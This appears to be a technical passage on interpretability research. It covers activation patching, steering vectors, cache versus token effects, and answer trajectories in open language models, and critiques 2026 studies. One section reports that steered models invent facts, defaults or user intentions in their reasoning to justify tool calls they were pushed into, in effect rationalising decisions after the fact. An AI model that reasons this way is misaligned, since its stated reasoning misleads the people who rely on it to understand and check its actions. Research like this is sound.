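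In Gemma-3-4B, the "dog" and "cat" subspace did transfer to Tamil and Chinese prompts with the same two answers, at rates of 97% to 100%. It seems to promote particular tokens rather than select answers in general. The two researchers note that without the transfer test, the perfect score on the original pair would have looked like proof of a general mechanism.

A subspace might fail to transfer because the model really uses a separate direction for each pair of words, so the failure alone doesn't show an illusion. In the two Gemma models, the subspace partly lined up with the average difference between activations for the two answers, which supports this explanation. In Qwen3-8B it barely lined up, so an illusion is harder to rule out there.

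### Activations outside the normal range

The patched activation in the example, $(0, 2)$, never occurs when the model reads a normal prompt. Researchers call such activations *divergent representations*. The model's later layers may respond to them in ways that don't reflect how it usually works. Strong steering or a patch that combines parts of two very different runs can produce them.

A flip score makes this problem worse if it compares only the permitted answers, because a badly disrupted model can rank "cat" slightly above "dog" even when it would almost certainly output something else. Thavarasa and Sukumar reject such flips with a label-mass gate, which requires the permitted answers to have a minimum total probability.

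But neither a destroyed answer nor an unchanged one counts as a flip under the gate, so a flip rate of zero could mean that the patch had no effect or that it broke the model. The swapped rules in the condition experiment help to exclude the second possibility. At layers 20 to 22, one donor with a swapped rule flipped almost no answers and the other flipped nearly all of them, so vectors from such prompts don't generally break the output.

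Another control copies in the activation vector from an unrelated prompt with the same answer, a swap that shouldn't change the model's answer. In Gemma-3-4B, it flipped the answer in only about 4% of cases. Unlike a random vector, the copied vector is one the model produces, so this control tests whether replacing the vector is disruptive in itself.

The most direct check is to have the model generate replies. When Zavattari and colleagues applied the stronger steering to Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of replies were well-formed actions and 95% chose the right item. This is good evidence that the model was still working properly, even though the activation had exceeded its typical value.

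In the temporal-conflict study, by contrast, no intervention reliably made the models produce the newer office-holder when they generated text freely. The output was often a definition or contained no name at all. This is probably due in large part to the models not having been trained to follow instructions. Even so, the study's flips are changes in which of two names has the higher average log probability, and the models would often have written neither name.

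### A push towards one answer

Some interventions flip answers by favouring one answer regardless of the question. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* shows how easily this bias can be mistaken for a more selective effect. The study places trained vectors before a logic problem to make a model call valid arguments invalid, or inconsistent statements consistent. Across new wordings and prompts, the vectors flipped 72% to 90% of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while damaging fewer than 2% of the correct answers in the other class.

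A model that always answered "invalid" would look even more precise than this result, because it would flip the answer to every valid argument and get all the others right. After several further tests, the study attributes most of the effect to a broad preference for one answer. In the two Qwen models, simple formulas based on the starting margin and the correct answer often predicted which answers would flip, but not how far the margins would move.

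The same problem affects attempts to find where a choice is made. A vector that always pushes towards "cat" can flip "dog" to "cat" at any layer where it reaches the output, including layers that play no part in applying the rule. Testing both directions guards against this. Thavarasa and Sukumar patched from true to false and from false to true, and a constant push towards "cat" would have failed in one of those directions. Zavattari and colleagues steered only from asking towards acting, so their flip rates alone don't show whether steering changed how the model judges a request or gave it a general push to act.

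## Answers that depend on many generated tokens

Most of the experiments above score one token or a choice between two answers. A model that writes out its reasoning may generate hundreds of tokens before it answers. A change inside the model can then affect the answer by changing the words in that reasoning. Even if the words stay the same, the change can affect the answer through stored activations that the model uses to compute later tokens.

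### The token route and the cache route

The *key-value cache* holds the keys and values that attention stores for past tokens. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that at each step a transformer computes keys and values only for the newest token and reads the rest from the cache.

An internal change can affect later text both by flipping the token that the model emits (the *token route*) and by altering the keys and values that later layers compute at the same position (the *cache route*). The model also reads emitted tokens through the cache, but those entries can be rebuilt by running the model on the text, while the altered ones can't.

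An experiment in *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) isolates the effect of the cache. The researchers edited the output of the layer-29 MLP in a 36-layer model just before the model gave a two-digit number. The first digit was 1 in both cases, but the model completed the number as 17 without the edit and 15 with it. The text was identical when the model chose the second digit, so the difference must have come from the cache.

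Swapping all the altered cache entries between the two runs also swapped their continuations exactly. This had to happen, since the next step depends only on the emitted token and the cache, and the researchers treat it as a check on their method. Swapping the entries in only some layers was more informative. Each of three such swaps restored 17 in the edited run, but none produced 15 in the unedited run, possibly because the edited run preferred 15 by only a small margin and a partial change was enough to reverse that preference.

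The cache can also hold information about text that the model can no longer read. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a program deleted all but the most recent cache entries. The model could still answer a retrieval question about a code after the code's own entries were gone, because it had computed some of the remaining entries while the code was available. The experiment measured only whether retrieval worked, not which layers carried the information.

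### Three ways to apply a change

| How the experimenter applies the change | What can carry it to later steps |
|---|---|
| Once, then recomputes the cache from the text | The emitted token |
| Once, and keeps the cache | The emitted token and the altered keys and values |
| At every step | Both of these, plus a new push at each step |

Without an intervention, keeping the cache and recomputing it should give the same result. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this from the fact that attention cannot use later tokens, so a position's keys and values depend only on the text up to that position. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested this on six models, each of which generated the same 30 tokens either way, though rounding differences could still change a token in longer texts. The paper concludes that the cache only saves time, which is true of an undisturbed model. After a single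 internal change, however, the only remaining trace of that change may be in the cache.

Adding the same vector at every position and every step amounts to running a different model, whose output can differ from the original model's at any step. That output still depends only on the text, so using a stored cache gives the same result as recomputing the cache with the vector included.

### Whether an unchanged token discards the noise

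A model that reasons in words chooses a token at every step. In *latent chain of thought*, the model instead feeds its final vector back in as the next input. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that choosing tokens protects a model from small internal errors. Their proof compares a clean run with a noisy one under greedy decoding.

1. Both runs read the same prompt. The noise changes the logits but not the top token, so both emit the same token.
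2. At the next step both runs read the same text, so they compute the same logits before any new noise arrives.
3. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the noise never changes the final answer.

If the top token is the same at every step, the texts are the same, whatever happens inside the model. The more substantial claim is that noise too weak to change one token can't help change a later one. This requires the logits to depend only on the text, which the proof assumes by taking a model "conditioned strictly on the discrete history".

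The premise that an internal change affects later tokens only through the generated text holds if the experimenter makes a single change and recomputes the cache. It generally fails if they keep the altered cache. For example, suppose a change at a middle layer lowers the current token's margin from 2 nats to 1.5, so the token stays the same. If the altered keys and values then lower the next token's margin from 0.2 nats to −0.1, that token flips. The premise also fails for steering at every step, even with a recomputed cache, because the logits depend on the added vector as well as the text.

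Zou and colleagues tested their theory on 330 school mathematics problems using GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a very small and old model. As they increased the noise, the accuracy of the version that reasoned in words stayed flat at first and then fell sharply, while the latent version lost accuracy from the start.

However, the two models did not receive comparable noise. In the model that reasoned in words, the researchers added noise just before the unembedding, where it can't enter the cache. In the latent model, they added it to the vector that became the next input. The flat part of the first curve therefore shows that small changes to the logits don't flip confident tokens, but the experiment didn't test whether noise has an effect through the cache. Adding noise at a middle layer, with and without recomputing the cache, would test this.

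Their claim that noise must accumulate in latent reasoning is also stronger than their proof supports. The proof derives an upper limit on the error, but the theorem states that limit as an exact value. If each step shrinks differences between vectors, the error can level off. The researchers report that the latent vectors converge over the six steps, as one would expect if the steps shrink differences.

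### What an answer stores for later questions

A token already in the text can influence answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Each conversation had two yes-or-no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as either "Yes" or "No" and compared the model's preference on the second question between the two cases. The study used 3,600 question pairs about 120 subjects.

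Changing this one token moved the probability of "Yes" on the second question by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the models, and by 0.71 in Qwen3-0.6B. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model.

To find out how later positions read the first answer, Armstrong left the word "No" in the text but changed the activation at its position, and therefore the cache, to match "Yes" from a chosen layer upwards. In the Qwen models, starting the patch anywhere in roughly the first third of the layers reproduced nearly all the effect of writing "Yes", and in some of them this remained true well past the middle. Later positions must therefore have read most of the answer from keys and values in deeper layers, which the patch had changed. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the effect began to shrink when the patch started 15% to 30% of the way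 through the layers, so later positions had started reading the answer in earlier layers.

A single direction accounts for most of the effect. Armstrong averaged the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations over many questions, then held activations at a fixed value along the resulting direction at every position in a band of layers. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, at most 15% of the effect remained, compared with 75% to 106% with a random direction. But the intervention affected more than the influence of earlier answers. Even a gentler version that left the first token of the conversation unchanged switched 34% of Qwen3-4B's answers to single questions between yes and no. The direction must therefore also carry some of that model's general tendency to say yes or no.

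The system prompt, as well as the stored direction, can affect which way the next answer moves. In one version of Qwen3-4B, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when the system prompt described an opinion survey, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

Armstrong scored the second answer by its log-odds rather than by whether it flipped. On about two thirds of the test pairs, the model gave its second answer a probability of at least 0.99 when asked that question alone, so even a sizeable shift might leave the answer unchanged. Removing the direction worked equally well on these pairs and on those where the model was less certain, so counting flips could have missed much of the effect. The experiment does not show whether an answer the model generates itself has the same effect as one the researcher inserts.

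### Changing a few tokens without touching activations

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, tested the effect of changing tokens alone. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, solved mathematics problems while the much stronger Qwen3-8B processed the same text. Where the two models' predictions differed enough, the stronger model supplied one token and the small model then continued. The small model computed its own keys and values for that token, so the stronger model could influence it only through the text.

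The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens from the stronger model | How the researchers chose the positions | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| 25% | At random | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 25% | From the start of the text | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| About 4% | By disagreement | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| About 13% | By disagreement | 52.4% | 80.0% |

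Replacing tokens at 4% of positions, chosen by disagreement, helped slightly more than replacing 25% at random. With 13% replaced, the small model did better than the version of Qwen3-0.6B trained for reasoning, which had an accuracy of 43.4%. In the 400 problems Shen and colleagues examined individually, 152 answers changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. Words they classed as planning, such as those beginning a check, made up 1.9% of ordinary tokens but 33.3% of the replacements.

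This is strong evidence that a few tokens can redirect a long solution. But the stronger model chose each replacement after reading the entire problem and the solution so far, so the replacements could reflect its knowledge of what to do next. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model had nearly solved the problems alone.

The disagreement score is a cross-entropy, so it equals the small model's entropy plus the KL divergence from the small model's distribution to the stronger model's. A position can therefore score highly just because the small model is undecided, even if the stronger model has the same distribution. Choosing positions by the small model's entropy alone recovered most of the improvement, so the tokens that matter most may often be ones that a small internal change could flip.

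### Steering before and after a decisive token

The effect of steering may also depend on how uncertain the model's final answer still is. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama-3.2 3B on four reasoning problems. At each token of a solution, the researchers substituted likely alternatives, let the model finish many times, and recorded how often it reached each final answer. They then steered the model towards a particular answer by adding a vector at every step from that token onwards, and counted how many of ten continuations reached it.

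In one problem, the model had to calculate the profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but at token 114 the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and it eventually answered "3% loss". Steering towards the correct answer often worked before that word, but its success rate then fell almost to zero. The researchers were still adding the vector at every step, so in this case one word in the text affected the answer more than repeated changes to the activations did.

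Across the token positions of this problem, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the original probability of reaching the target answer, both on logarithmic scales. Zur and colleagues infer that steering works best while the model is uncertain. That is plausible, but the evidence covers only four problems, and part of the correlation would arise even if steering were equally strong at every position.

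They measured success by how much the target answer's probability rose. Suppose steering always adds 2 nats to that answer's log-odds. A probability of 0.01 then rises by 0.06, a probability of 0.3 by 0.46, and a probability of 0.9 by 0.09. The same push produces the largest gain when the answer is in doubt. Comparing changes in log-odds instead would show whether uncertain models also respond more strongly to steering.

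Zur and colleagues also trained probes to predict the distribution of final answers from activations partway through a solution. On ten problems, a probe on Llama's own activations had an average KL error of 0.11 at layer 8, compared with 0.19 for a probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, reading the same text. Llama's activations therefore predict its final answers better than Gemma's do. But these runs had no interventions, so the text and Llama's weights fully determined its activations, and the difference reflects how Llama processes the text rather than information missing from the text.

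### Answers that change during the reasoning

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tracked a model's answer over the course of its reasoning. After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The resulting sequence of answers is an *answer trajectory*. They called a change of answer that reverses within about three sentences a *transient flip*.

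These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the number of reasoning traces in brackets. The researchers also smoothed the trajectories by counting a new answer only after it had lasted several sentences.

| Task | Answer never changed | Changes per trace | Changes after smoothing | Transient flips per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (1,000) | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Numerical answer (500) | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 3.40 |
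| Search query (1,000) | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Choice of tool (1,000) | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in 32% of cases overall, but this average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. After smoothing, the answer changed in 76.5% of numerical problems and 1.2% of tool choices.

For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the most probable option. If two options are nearly tied, each new sentence can reverse their order while barely changing their probabilities, so many transient flips may come from near ties. Measuring the margin between the options after each sentence would show how many do. For search queries and tool choices, they sampled the forced answers, so some of those changes may be due to chance.

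On average, Qwen3-4B generated another 760 tokens after its answer had changed for the last time. Those tokens may still have been useful, because the last change is known only in hindsight and a check that confirmed the answer might have overturned it. A better test is to stop early without knowing how the reasoning would end. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to decide when to stop. It saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, so the later reasoning seldom improved the answer.

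A stable trajectory shows only that the answer doesn't change in an undisturbed run. It doesn't show that the answer would survive an intervention.

### Steering a decision and the reasoning that follows

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether models decide before they start reasoning if they will use an external tool. They trained probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

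They then took the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and activations that didn't, and added or subtracted it while the model read the prompt and as it generated each token. They tested each combination on 100 new examples per direction. These are the flip rates at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call to no call | No call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
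| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Same, with reasoning turned off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Same, with reasoning turned off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions in any model, so random variation or general disruption is unlikely to have caused the flips.

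In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned about the request and then set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the original and steered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. They classified 53 of these as reasoning that contained invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call. When steering stopped a tool call, the reasoning typically contained more hesitation or changes of direction.

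Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode their decision before reasoning and then rationalise it. The probes support the claim that the decision is encoded early, although they may partly be detecting features of the request that make a tool call likely. The steering results are weaker evidence for an early decision because the vector acted throughout the reasoning, so it may have changed the decision early on or gradually as the model wrote. Steering only the last token of the prompt, and keeping the cache, would test the early decision more directly.

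Steering flipped Qwen3-4B's answers more often with reasoning turned on, which suggests that steering has more effect when the model generates more text. Steering acts at each step, and a sentence in favour of a tool call makes the next such sentence more likely. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the cases that flipped had longer reasoning before steering than those that didn't, though the difference was tiny in one combination. Length may not be the cause, however, because longer reasoning may also be a sign of harder cases in which the model was less certain.

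Steering often made the reasoning longer too. When steering did not change Qwen3-4B's decision to call a tool on When2Call, the model's reasoning still grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. A flip rate would not measure this change because the decision stayed the same.

### Separating the two routes

Comparing an ordinary run with a steered run measures the effect steering has through the generated tokens together with all its other effects. To separate them, an experimenter can save the reasoning from both runs and give each text to the model with steering on and off.

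| Reasoning text | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| From the original run | Original answer | Effect of steering when the words stay the same |
| From the steered run | Effect of the changed words alone | Full effect |

If text generated under steering changes the decision even with steering off, the words alone are sufficient. If steering changes the decision while the model reads the original reasoning, the effect doesn't require different words. Steering then acts through the altered cache and possibly directly on the answer. Turning steering off just before the answer excludes the direct effect.

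The token replacements by Shen and colleagues and the cache swaps in *When Every Choice Is Correct* each isolate one route, but in different models and tasks, so their results can't show which route matters more in general.

### Why divergence on fixed text can miss a changed answer

Teacher forcing prevents a changed token from affecting later tokens, which is why the changed answer didn't show up in the earlier example where a model wrote 7 instead of 9. How much of the effect it misses depends on how the models generate text and how the researcher adds up the divergence.

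Let $P$ and $Q$ be the original and altered models' distributions over complete texts, with $p_t$ and $q_t$ their next-token distributions at position $t$. If both models sample their tokens, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q_t(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The researcher samples many texts from the original model, adds up the next-token KL divergence between the original and perturbed models along each text, and averages the totals. The result is the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over texts. The final answer is part of the text, so the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers can't be larger.

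The sum matters because small differences per token add up. An average of 0.0005 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 2,000 tokens, which is enough for the probability of a final answer to fall from 90% to about 24%. A single text can mislead, though, since it may not contain the positions where the models differ most.

Greedy decoding can turn a tiny divergence into a different answer. Suppose a model starts a solution with "add" with probability 0.51 and "subtract" with probability 0.49, and "add" always leads to the answer 12 and "subtract" to 8. An internal change swaps the two probabilities and affects nothing else. On the original text, the KL divergence is 0.0008 nats at that word and zero everywhere else, an average of 0.000004 over 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes from 12 to 8. Under sampling, the probability of 12 falls only from 51% to 49%, so the low divergence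 accurately reflects the small change in answers.

The fixed text also contains only the "add" solution, so teacher forcing on it would not detect even a large effect of the internal change later in the "subtract" solution. The researcher can look for such effects by also scoring both models on the altered model's text, and by letting both generate freely and comparing their answers.
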